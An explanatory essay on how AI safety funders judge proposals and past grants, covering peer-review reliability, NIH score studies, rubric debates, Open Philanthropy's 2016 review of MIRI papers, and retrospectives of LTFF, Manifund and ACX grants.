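Here r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of reviewers. If r is 0.25, three reviewers give an average with a reliability of 0.5. Nine reviewers give 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. The four Norwegian funders averaged three to five reviewers and would have needed 8 to 14 to reach that level. Nine reviews for each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would total 7,200, in a field with few experts to write them.

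Most of the disagreement arose from how particular reviewers read particular applications. Removing every reviewer's general tendency to score high or low would have reduced it by only about 1.5%. Generous scoring does not affect the S-process, but the benefit of this is limited because Ana and Ben would still disagree about the theory group. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more, but their reviews showed about 15% more disagreement, perhaps because specialists noticed more to argue about.

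Some programmes do report good agreement between reviewers. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers for a large European Union fellowship and training programme generally agreed closely, even before they met to discuss a proposal. Studies measure agreement in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. For example, if nearly every application is good, reviewers can give them all similar scores but disagree about which is best.

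### Do scores predict results?

Reviewers might disagree and still be right on average. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 NIH research grants made between 1980 and 2008. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship held after they accounted for the researchers' publication records, earlier grants and institutions.

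Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that this sample included grants with scores too poor to be funded in later years. When they reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would rank them correctly 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

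They suggested that reviewers could simply identify the top fifth of applications and let a lottery, or the funder's priorities, decide among them.

The figures also provide an argument against the lottery. A score ten percentile points better was associated with about 96 more citations on average, and the median grant had about 128. That difference looks useful for a funder making thousands of grants, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two applications, because individual grants typically received about 600 citations more or fewer than their scores predicted. Some of the 96 may not be due to the panel's judgment. Papers attracted more citations in later years, when funded grants also tended to have better scores, and the NIH often cut the budgets of grants it funded despite weaker scores.

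Both studies could follow only grants that received money. They therefore can't show whether the panels were right to turn down the others.

### What carries over to alignment

Reviewers of alignment proposals probably also show low agreement. The problem extends beyond medicine, since Hesselberg and colleagues cite reliabilities of 0.17 to 0.37 for single reviews at the National Science Foundation and 0.26 at Austria's main science fund. Agreement may well be lower in alignment, because its experts disagree about which problems matter as well as how well a proposal tackles them. It may be a little higher for the more mathematical proposals, since disagreement in the Norwegian data was lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, though by a modest margin.

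The Alignment Project's design may also have made its final panel's job harder. Sponsors helped all 101 shortlisted teams fix weaknesses in their proposals. If that worked, the proposals became better and more alike, and the panel had to choose among similarly strong proposals, which is what reviewers do worst. The coaching would still be worthwhile if it improved the research itself, but that gain would come from the sponsors' help rather than the panel's scoring.

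The results on prediction are harder to apply to alignment. Citations are a questionable measure of impact even in medicine. An alignment project may aim to produce a test that three companies use, or to show that a popular approach doesn't work, and its citation count may be a poor measure of whether it succeeded.

There are also too few alignment grants to repeat the NIH studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a link between scores and results as weak as the one Fang and colleagues found, a fund would need about 1,000 scored grants with known results. The Alignment Project made 60 grants in its first round. Even if its panel's scores were as informative as the NIH's, the results of those grants probably couldn't show it.

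### The dispute over written rubrics

In 2025 the head of a US advocacy group that several funders had turned down published a long complaint about how AI safety funding is distributed. He argued that the major funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview, the SFF and the LTFF, relied on informal judgement and had no written rubric that gave each criterion a number of points and explained what earned them. He had sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders, and said that none of their corrections changed this main claim.

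He had an obvious stake, and his examples came from policy work, but his criticism still applies to research grants. Open Philanthropy had published criteria, such as an applicant's track record and theory of change, but it weighed them "holistically", so a rejected applicant could not tell which one had counted against them. LTFF managers gave each application a single score from −5 to +5 and funded it if the average cleared a threshold, which had risen to 2.9. An application could score 2 because a weak team had proposed a good idea or because a strong team had proposed a dull one.

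Under his proposal, funders would score each criterion and add up the points, but could overrule the total if they wrote down why. He estimated that designing and explaining such rubrics would cost about half a percent of the money granted.

One LTFF manager replied that he doubted any functional fund had formal criteria, and that the LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles. His first point goes too far, since the Alignment Project published five criteria and used them to award £27 million, although it did not publish points or weights. His second point is stronger, because if a fund wants its managers to back different kinds of work, a common rubric could push them all towards the same kind. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben are useful to the SFF because they would fill in a rubric differently.

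Other objections concern what a rubric can capture. A grantmaker quoted in Sophie Kim's 2026 post *What's wrong with grantmaking* asks how competent applicants are and how strongly people who have worked with them endorse them. A form can record the answers, but someone first has to call the referee and notice any hesitation. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would try to maximise their scores. The complainant replied that funders could add a criterion for quality whenever applicants started inflating quantity. His model was public funding for homelessness services, where an assessor can count the apartments a programme has provided and inspect the beds. An alignment fund has much less to count. It could give points for clear baselines and finished code, but a theorist with an important half-formed idea would score badly.

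The peer-review studies partly support both sides. NIH reviewers already work from an official set of criteria, and three of the four Norwegian funders shared the same three criteria from 2019. Reviewers at all of these funders still disagreed, so publishing a list of criteria isn't enough to produce agreement. But NIH reviewers who found similar numbers of weaknesses gave different scores, which is a reason to spell out what each score means, as the complaint asked. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and rubrics, with examples of what deserves a given score, but they expect only small gains.

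A rubric could be useful even if reviewers still disagreed and the fund often overruled it. If reviewers score the team, the idea and the likelihood that the results will be used separately, the fund could later begin to learn which of its reasons for supporting a grant were good. A single score would only let it check whether its overall judgment of the grant was right.

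## Judging finished work by reports, output counts and expert reading

Once a project is under way, a funder can supplement its forecast by asking the grantee for reports, counting what the project has produced, or having an expert read the work. Reports and counts take little enough work that a funder can use them for every grant. Expert reading takes far more, but an expert can find a faulty proof that wouldn't show up in a count of papers.

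### Reports and payment in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project pays its grantees each month, after they have done that month's work and reported on their milestones. The AI Security Institute may make one payment in advance, only in exceptional cases.

Suppose a small nonprofit wins a £240,000 grant to spend a year building the hypothetical detector of false answers. If it spends £20,000 a month, it has to find the first £20,000 itself, and another £20,000 if the institute takes a month to process the first report. A university can usually cover that, but a two-person group may struggle. The arrangement protects the institute, which will have paid for at most three months of work if the team gives up after three months.

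At the AI Security Institute, the Research Sponsor who helps a team with its full application normally stays involved afterwards. During the proposal stage, the institute decides how closely it will monitor the project. It told applicants to expect monthly calls with the sponsor and reports against agreed financial and other measures, with lighter demands on small or short projects. Sponsors may also visit. A team that foresees a delay must warn the institute. If the team can't finish, the institute holds a formal review, and the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back unless the team has good reasons.

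At the end of the grant, the grantee submits a report on its findings, deliverables and outcomes, along with any financial and impact assessments the institute requires. Acceptable deliverables include papers, code, experiments and prototypes. The Alignment Project's own team then checks whether the grantee has met all the agreed outcomes. These "outcomes" are whatever the two sides agreed, and may well be outputs such as a paper or a working prototype.

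These methods are quite good at checking whether a grantee delivers what it promised. The nonprofit passes if it releases its detector and paper on time, and the institute will probably notice within a month or two if the money is spent on something else.

The final report is much less informative about impact, mainly because of its timing. The institute recommended projects of no more than two years, and the report is due when the work ends, before most companies could have tried the detector or outsiders could have confirmed that it works. An impact assessment written then is largely the grantee's forecast. The guidance for applicants doesn't mention a check a year or two later.

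The guidance also doesn't provide for an independent expert to read the finished work. The institute kept sponsors off the panel that chose the projects, and a sponsor who has since spent a year on monthly calls with the team has at least as much reason to be biased as they did then. But the sponsor may also be the only person at the institute who understands the work in detail, so excluding them could leave the final review without that knowledge.

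The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists similar terms for its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project. Private funders often ask for less. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which typically pays between $10,000 and a little over $300,000, requires brief updates on spending and progress against milestones. For longer or more expensive projects, the funder may pay in instalments and make the later ones depend on progress.

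### What to count, and when

Funders also count what their grantees produce. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) said that the 37 teams sharing the institute's $7.1 million had already published "scores of scientific papers with interesting results". That is reasonable evidence that the teams were working, but it doesn't show which papers mattered or how many the researchers would have published without the money.

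A more useful record covers several kinds of output and outcome and returns to them at fixed dates.

| What to record | When to check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | End of the grant, and a year later | The team finished something it was willing to publish | Whether the results are right or anyone needed them |
| Code and datasets | End of the grant, and a year later | Other people can test and reuse the work | What people who downloaded it did with it |
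| Citations | One and three years after the grant | Other researchers noticed the work | Whether they used it, criticised it or mentioned it in passing |
| Posts held | Six months and two years after | People stayed in the field | What they do there, or whether they needed the grant to get there |
| Organisations founded | Three years after | Someone could raise money and hire staff | Whether the organisation does any good |
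| Follow-on funding | One and three years after | Another funder was willing to pay | Whether that funder made up its own mind |

The fund needs the same information from before the grant. If a researcher already published three papers a year, three papers in a year of the grant are no evidence that the money changed anything.

Comparing grants at the same age matters because older grants have had longer to collect results. A paper from a 2025 grant with 20 citations is ahead of a paper from a 2023 grant with 60 if the older paper had only ten when it was the same age.

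Someone should also read at least a sample of what the fund is counting. For example, the detector paper could have 35 citations after a year: thirty in lists of related work, four in papers that compare their own method with the detector, and one in a paper showing that the detector fails on larger models. A fund that records only the total would miss the most important thing it could learn from these citations, which is that the detector may not work where people need it.

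80,000 Hours' *How to quantify research quality?* explains why the organisation began having evaluators score the quality of its posts on careers research. The organisation could easily track how popular its articles were and tried to track whether they changed readers' behaviour, but bad research can be both popular and persuasive.

### Training programmes

Publication counts are a particularly poor measure of training programmes, whose main output is trained people. Many participants go on to jobs in which they publish little, such as running an organisation or advising a government.

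People comparing such programmes could easily disagree about what to count instead. In the comments on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025), a post by the Open Philanthropy grantmaker Hazell, Michael Dickens expressed doubts about Horizon, a fellowship programme that places people in influential jobs. Another commenter, tlevin, replied that fellows' public work was a poor measure of almost any talent programme. tlevin thought it better to look at where participants ended up shortly afterwards and to add a subjective assessment of how good they were, but could share little evidence for that assessment and acknowledged that this was not a very satisfying answer.

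Dickens accepted that the fellows were talented and that Horizon was good at placing them. He worried that they might not use their positions to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and thought their public work would be better evidence of whether they did. His concern is reasonable, because a job title shows only that someone has an opportunity, not how they use it. But public work is incomplete evidence too, since an official who improves a rule may leave no public record of it. To find out what the alumni have done, a funder will have to ask people who work with them.

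Funders may also disagree about which jobs count as successes. Dickens cited figures for MATS, a research training programme, showing that 80% of its alumni worked on AI safety and 10% on capabilities, or making AI more powerful. He guessed that the programme was still worthwhile. That is true only if eight safety researchers do more good than one capabilities researcher does harm. It also depends on what the alumni would have done without the programme, which alumni surveys try to establish. About 27% of the alumni worked at AI companies. Another commenter considered recruiting for Anthropic harmful, so she might count a job there as a failure, while Hazell would count it as a success.

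### Expert reading and the MIRI reviews

Expert reading takes the least effort when one person rates finished work against a list of criteria. Sempere (2020) tried this in *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*, with criteria such as whether a project inspired further work, whether it could be applied directly and whether it cleared up the researcher's own confusions. Some of the criteria didn't suit research. It was hard, for instance, to say whether abstract theorising was tractable. The list also included positive comments and upvotes from casual readers, which again risked rewarding popularity.

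Open Philanthropy conducted a far more thorough review in 2016, when it was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had spent years on mathematical questions about how an advanced AI system should reason. Few academics worked on these questions, and Open Philanthropy found the research unusually hard to evaluate.

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five recent papers or results that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more hiring. Favouring recent work also avoided papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Four were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a system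 can reason reliably about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy then divided the job of reading them:

- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Their job was to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of the technical subject.
- Four technical advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, judged whether the work advanced MIRI's own plans and whether it would help to reduce risks from AI. Two of the four read each of the four written papers.
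- Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. He and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, which MIRI had not written up and wanted to keep confidential.

The staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions. Open Philanthropy later published reviews of three of the papers, without the reviewers' names.

The review form for outsiders included a useful question about how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The suggested answers, such as a month's work for a graduate student or six months for one of only a few people in the field, give reviewers a more definite scale than words like "impressive".

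Overall, the reviewers found the papers technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its discussion with the advisers by comparing the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. If Coefficient Giving is right that such AI may arrive within the next few years, this stronger doubt would now apply to MIRI's research.

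Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, had written down what he expected the outside reviewers to think. The table compares his forecasts, given in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), with what happened.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Outside reviewers' opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The only reviewer was impressed |
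| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One liked the general area but not the problems chosen; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found gaps in the main proof; the other thought it added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Reviews not public; "very mixed", counting the advisers |

Soares had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did, but suspected that someone could repair the proof with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

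### What followed from the reviews

Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years and deciding against it. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy might have given nothing if it had considered only the technical work.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it didn't fully trust its own assessment. Its other reasons had little to do with the five papers. MIRI had been among the first to describe the problem of aligning an AI's values in detail. It had also supported other researchers and helped start two organisations that Open Philanthropy now funded. A review of papers could not measure these contributions, though a record of later posts and organisations founded could have captured some of them. Open Philanthropy also counted the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the evaluation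 as a reason to pay them something.

It expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. By then it would probably need a clearer case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

The renewal came sooner and was much larger than that plan suggested. Open Philanthropy (2017) granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual amount. The main change was that a machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed *logical induction*, the result that MIRI had earlier kept confidential. The researcher had an outstanding reputation in the field and was interested in AI safety, and at least one close adviser considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research.

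On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the area, so it was less worried that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

### Choosing the reviewers

The published reviews of the reflection paper show how hard it is to find one person who can judge both quality and relevance. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called the paper an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, and both doubted that the problem it addressed would matter for practical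 AI systems. One rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and the other less promising than usual.

These opinions are compatible, because a paper can be an excellent solution to a problem that will never arise. If Open Philanthropy had asked only the outside expert, it would have greatly overestimated the paper's likely impact, at least in its advisers' view. Without the expert, though, it would have had to guess at the paper's quality.

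Reading each paper separately also made it easy to miss how the results were connected. Soares agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the discovery that the simple methods in the two papers seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages had led to logical induction. A funder can avoid this problem by asking the grantee which results belong together and giving them to the same reviewer.

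Asking how difficult a result was can also mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior MIRI researcher, argued before the reviews that ideas people could use in a safe AI would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem might think anyone could have come up with them. This is a fair warning against confusing difficulty with value, but an idea that looks too simple may in fact be inadequate.

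The disagreement over relevance extended beyond the papers. One adviser cited a fix for a common learning algorithm that tends to be overoptimistic as an example of more promising research. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought existing machine learning researchers would do it anyway. He was also more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a theoretical understanding of how it reasons.

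MIRI had also warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, an unimpressed reviewer was weak evidence that MIRI had made little progress, though the warning sounds like an excuse.

Suppose a reader would be unimpressed by real progress 80% of the time, and by research that was making no progress 95% of the time. If a funder initially saw a 50% chance of real progress, one unimpressed review would lower that estimate only to 46%, while one impressed review would raise it to 80%. This helps explain how a single favourable review could matter so much in 2017.

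But the number of people the funder asked also matters. If exactly one of ten such readers is impressed, the funder should put the chance of progress back at about 46%, because that result is slightly more likely when there has been no progress (32%) than when there has (27%). The case for the larger grant therefore depends on the new reviewer having been a much better judge than the others, not just the one who liked the work. Open Philanthropy listed the reviewer's qualifications for this reason, but outsiders can't check them without a name. A funder can reduce the temptation to keep looking for a favourable opinion by choosing its reviewers, and how much weight to give each, before any of them reads the work.

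### Circular esteem

Two of the three qualifications were other people's opinions of the reviewer. Funders often have to rely on such opinions, because for much alignment research there is not yet any other way to show its value.

Some claims can be tested directly, such as the claim that the hypothetical detector meets the fund's target for catching false answers. But passing the test shows only that the detector works on today's models. The claim that it would work on a system far more capable than any person is still a prediction, and so is the claim that it would make companies safer. When researchers call such work good, they partly mean that they expect it to be useful later.

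Funders naturally give more weight to the predictions of respected researchers. Engineers can earn respect by building things that work, but alignment researchers earn much of theirs from other respected researchers who think their work is promising, so the basis for that respect can become circular.

In a hypothetical group of four researchers, each starts with 25 points of standing. In every round, each passes all their points to the colleagues whose work they admire. Dana and Eli admire only each other. Farah splits her points evenly between Gus and Dana, and Gus splits his evenly between Farah and Eli. After one round, Dana and Eli have 37.5 points each, and Farah and Gus have 12.5 each. After five rounds, Dana and Eli have about 49 each, and Farah and Gus have less than one each.

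Nobody has done new research in the meantime. The numbers would be the same if Dana and Eli were wrong about everything. A fund that asked this group's two most respected members for advice would hear from two people who admire each other, and it might take their agreement as confirmation.

Real research communities are less closed than this, and their members read one another's work. But a newcomer with an unpopular idea may have no quick way to show that it works, and the people whose approval would help became prominent by pursuing other ideas. As a field grows and nobody can read everything, a researcher's fame probably counts for more.

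Experts sometimes agree because they have checked a claim, not because they defer to one another. The reviewer who found gaps in MIRI's proof was anonymous, so MIRI couldn't rely on the reviewer's reputation, and it checked the objection. A funder should value specific criticism like this more than general praise from someone famous. It can ask reviewers which claims they have checked and which they are taking on trust, and collect their opinions before they hear what others think.

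Citations, jobs and follow-on funding are among the usual output counts, but they all depend partly on what other people in the field think of the researcher. Open Philanthropy worried in 2016 that a large grant to MIRI would signal more confidence than it had. If another donor had given money because of Open Philanthropy's $500,000 grant, and Open Philanthropy had then counted that donation as evidence that MIRI was doing well, it would have been relying on its own opinion twice. Before counting a later grant as a success, a fund should therefore find out whether the new funder read the work or just trusted the first funder.

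## Looking back over a batch of past grants

A *retrospective* compares how a batch of past grants turned out with what the fund hoped for when it made them. Published examples are rare in this field. The one with the clearest results came from an outsider who worked mostly from web searches.

### How to run a retrospective

The reviewer starts by writing down which grants the review covers, such as every alignment research grant the fund paid in 2024. The list should come from the payment records, because newsletters and success stories tend to omit grants that led nowhere and grants whose recipients returned the money.

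The reviewer also has to decide what counts as one case. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists 331 grants to 201 projects, because several regrantors often support the same project. Five regrantors gave to Forethought, which studies how the world could handle superintelligent AI. A reviewer who treated each grant as a case would count Forethought's success or failure five times.

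If a fund has too many grants to review them all, it can choose some at random, but it should include all the large ones. Suppose it made ten grants above $100,000 and 50 smaller ones. It reviews all ten large grants and a random 20 of the small ones, and finds that nine of the large and eight of the small succeeded. That is 17 of the 30 reviewed, or 57%. But the 20 small grants are a sample of 50, of which about 20 probably succeeded, so the best estimate for the whole batch is 29 out of 60, or 48%.

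Next, someone who doesn't know how the grants turned out should read the applications, the evaluators' notes and any recorded predictions, and write down what the fund expected from each grant. Some expectations are easy to recover. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for a one-day biosecurity summit straight after an industry conference, and anyone can check whether the summit took place. Others are harder. In the same round the fund helped Shahar Avin, who used role-play to study AI strategy, to hire a research assistant. The fund said it liked his earlier work and that several people it trusted had recommended him. Those reasons don't show how much the fund expected the assistant to add, so the reviewer will have to guess and should label the answer as a guess.

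The fund also needs to set its categories before anyone looks at results. They should include one for grants that did harm and another for grants the reviewer can't judge. It helps to rate how valuable a grant was separately from how it did compared with expectations. The fund needs a rule for researchers who changed their plans, too.

Each grant should then get the same search, perhaps half an hour online, an email to the grantee and a question to someone who might have used the work. A reviewer who keeps looking until they find a result for a favourite grant, but gives the others five minutes, will mostly confirm what they already believed. The result can also depend on whom the reviewer asks. In the discussion of *Review of past grants*, a 2024 post criticising the LTFF, one of the fund's managers cited a game about an AI that makes paperclips. About 450,000 people had played it in its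 first 11 days, but the manager didn't know of anyone who had gone into AI safety because of it, or of any other lasting effect. Someone replied that they knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from the game.

A second person should rate the grants from the same evidence without seeing the first person's ratings. Suppose the two sort 40 grants into successes and failures and agree on 28 of them, or 70%. If each called half the grants successes at random, they would still agree about 50% of the time. A common measure called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

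Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Because this is low, the fund should publish how often the two raters differed and avoid drawing conclusions from one or two grants.

Some grants will still have no rating. They should stay in the table in a row of their own, because removing them quietly changes the success rate. If a batch has s successes, f failures and m grants that nobody could judge, the success rate must lie between these limits:

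Lowest = s / (s + f + m)

Highest = (s + m) / (s + f + m)

### Sempere's review of the LTFF

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the LTFF's grants from its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in this field often post, hoping to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a fraction of the effort. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done this.

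He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or, after a change of plan, something similarly valuable. He set aside five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23. He kept most of the individual ratings private but published the totals.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
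| As expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Somewhat disappointing | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 13% |
| Too little found to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| All rated grants | 23 | | $803,650 | |

If success means meeting or beating expectations, 11 of the 23 grants succeeded. The success rate depends heavily on what happened to the six grants about which Sempere found very little information.

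| Treatment of those six grants | Success rate by number | Success rate by dollars |
|---|---|---|
| All six failed | 48% | 41% |
| Left out of the calculation | 65% | 63% |
| All six succeeded | 74% | 76% |

Leaving the six out amounts to assuming that they succeeded as often as the others. If they succeeded half as often, the overall rate by number would be about 56%. The range is wider in dollars because the six were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the rest. If the five grants that Sempere set aside are also included, the rate by number could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

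Sempere himself wrote of a "30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than any figure in the second table. He didn't explain how he got it, but he may have included the five grants he set aside in the total without counting them as successes, which would give 39% by number and 33% by dollars. Read alone, his phrase makes the fund's record look considerably worse than his own table suggests.

There is good reason to doubt that all six failed. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with little online presence had been unsuccessful, but when he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. He didn't report how many, so we can't use his finding to replace the range with a single figure. But learning the outcome of each of the six grants would narrow the range by about four percentage points, and the LTFF could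 have asked all six grantees directly.

### What "as expected" leaves out

One of Sempere's two published examples is a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser told him that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, when it became able to cover its own costs and moved its events online. Sempere, who couldn't read the centre's Russian website, thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier, and he judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

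That rating compares the centre with what people had hoped for, so it doesn't show whether $50,000 was a good price for keeping it open. A fund that expected little from all its grants could get an excellent score. The rating also depends on whose expectations the reviewer uses. Sempere found the fund's reasons for some grants opaque, so he must have supplied part of the expectation himself.

His other example was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents if much of the credit belonged to Miles's other income, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But he thought the important question was whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors,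 or changed society more broadly, and that was still uncertain.

Sempere's categories also don't distinguish a grant that did slightly better than expected from one that did a hundred times better. He later said the lack of any measure of total value was one of the things he liked least about the review. Without such a measure, readers could draw opposite conclusions from the same table. Sempere was disappointed by the success rate but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader immediately thought that so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk.

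Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. A fund could use this pattern, but funding only such people would exclude anyone who can't afford to start unpaid. The pattern may also be partly an illusion, because a web search finds more about established people. Someone who read the private version said that few of the ratings had surprised him, and that regular readers of the forums could probably guess most of them. This is reassuring if those readers are good judges. But Sempere rated the grants largely alone, and a reviewer who already knows people's reputations may be influenced by them. A second rater who didn't see the grantees' names could have tested for this.

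It is also unclear how far the results apply to the LTFF's later grants. Even if the fund had stayed the same, 11 successes out of 23 would be consistent with a long-run success rate between about 29% and 67%. But the fund changed. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) reports that it grew from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. To keep up, the fund stopped requiring detailed reports on its reasons for each grant. It also stopped requiring all grantees to be named publicly, and between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of its funding went to grants it didn't disclose. An outsider who repeated Sempere's review for that period would therefore be unable to identify every grant, and would have fewer of the original reasons to compare with the results.

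### Reviews of chosen examples

Manifund's 2025 review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, is much easier to read than a table of 23 ratings. But it can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Richardson chose three regrants that he considered particularly good. He had recently joined Manifund and called his opinions "low-confidence hot takes".

Richardson praised the regrantors' early funding of Timaeus, which was meant to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a model during training, was worth pursuing. He thought it was, citing several papers, a conference and talks at three leading AI companies. But he acknowledged that he wasn't well placed to judge the research, so his verdict rests largely on how other people received it. He also cited a $37,000 grant to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast that covers AI in China. It had grown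 from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers, and he was impressed by how early it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

The most useful of the three assessments is about a smaller grant, and it covers the original plan, what fell short and a second opinion. Two regrantors gave $9,000 towards the 2024 edition of a survey of AI safety research. The published survey was about as thorough as the previous one but got roughly half as many upvotes on the forum LessWrong. The more expensive version of the plan had also included a polished report for policymakers, which nobody produced. Richardson thought the result was a bit worse than he would have hoped, but said he would have supported the grant even if he had known it. He also disclosed that Neel Nanda, one of the two regrantors, was less enthusiastic. A full retrospective would give this much detail for every grant.

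The following year, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presented another list of successes and argued that, because a few grants account for most of the value, a few successes can prove the programme worthwhile. That can be true if the successes outweigh the money spent on all the other grants and any harm those grants did. But a donor also needs to know whether the regrantors are likely to succeed again, and judging that requires knowing how many other grants they made and what became of them. The grants on the list add up to about $741,000, or 15% of the $5.1 million on Manifund's dashboard.

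Manifund had also asked an AI tool, Claude Cowork, to rank its best regrants in retrospect, and Manifund included six of the tool's top eight in its own list. This may be an easy way to begin a proper review, since Manifund could also ask for the worst grants or for a rating of all 201 projects. However, the tool would have the same main problem as Sempere if it had access only to what people had put online.

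Critics can also choose which grants to highlight. *Review of past grants* focuses on $100,000 that the LTFF granted in July 2022 for a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, the post found no trace of the game. The person mainly responsible for the decision at the LTFF agreed that the grant was bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again, partly because money had been unusually plentiful in 2022. The fund's chair added that paying in stages, which the fund had not done, might have been a good idea.

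One commenter distinguished between games that don't become popular and games that never get made, which would be useful in any retrospective. Nobody can reliably predict whether a game will become popular, so an unpopular one may be a reasonable bet that failed. Whether a game gets made at all should be much less of a gamble, so if many grantees produced nothing, the fund probably had a problem with how it vetted them. According to the post, there were numerous other cases, many of them worse, but it didn't list them. The same commenter asked for a "fair" sample, with no cherry-picking in either direction.

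### The ACX Grants updates

Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, covers as many of his programme's grants as he could. The programme had spent about $3 million over two rounds on projects ranging from AI safety to anti-mosquito drones. He asked all the grantees for updates and printed many of their answers with his own comments. The 73 numbered entries include failures and two projects that returned their money.

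Grantees wrote most of the evidence themselves, and many didn't reply. Of the 40 projects in the three-year updates, 13 are marked as having no update or response, compared with only 4 of the 33 in the one-year updates. Waiting longer gives a project more time to have an effect, but the funder may also lose touch with more of the people who could describe it. Some requests had gone to spam folders, so a missing reply was again poor evidence that a project had failed. Alexander filled some gaps from public information but found nothing for two of the newer projects.

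Even a funder who follows a grantee's work can miss the results. Alexander funded a project to repeat new psychology experiments and did not notice that it had been running for years. It had completed 11 replications, nine of them successful.

One team Alexander funded set out to build software for checking the design of clinical trials. It wrote the software and a paper and showed them to regulators, then switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out. Alexander wrote that he almost always approves of such switches, though he still wondered what might have come of the original project. The team did not finish the project in its application, but the grant may have been a success if its later work counts. Accepting such changes is sensible, but a funder who always accepts them will find it hard to call any grant a failure unless the grantee stops working altogether.

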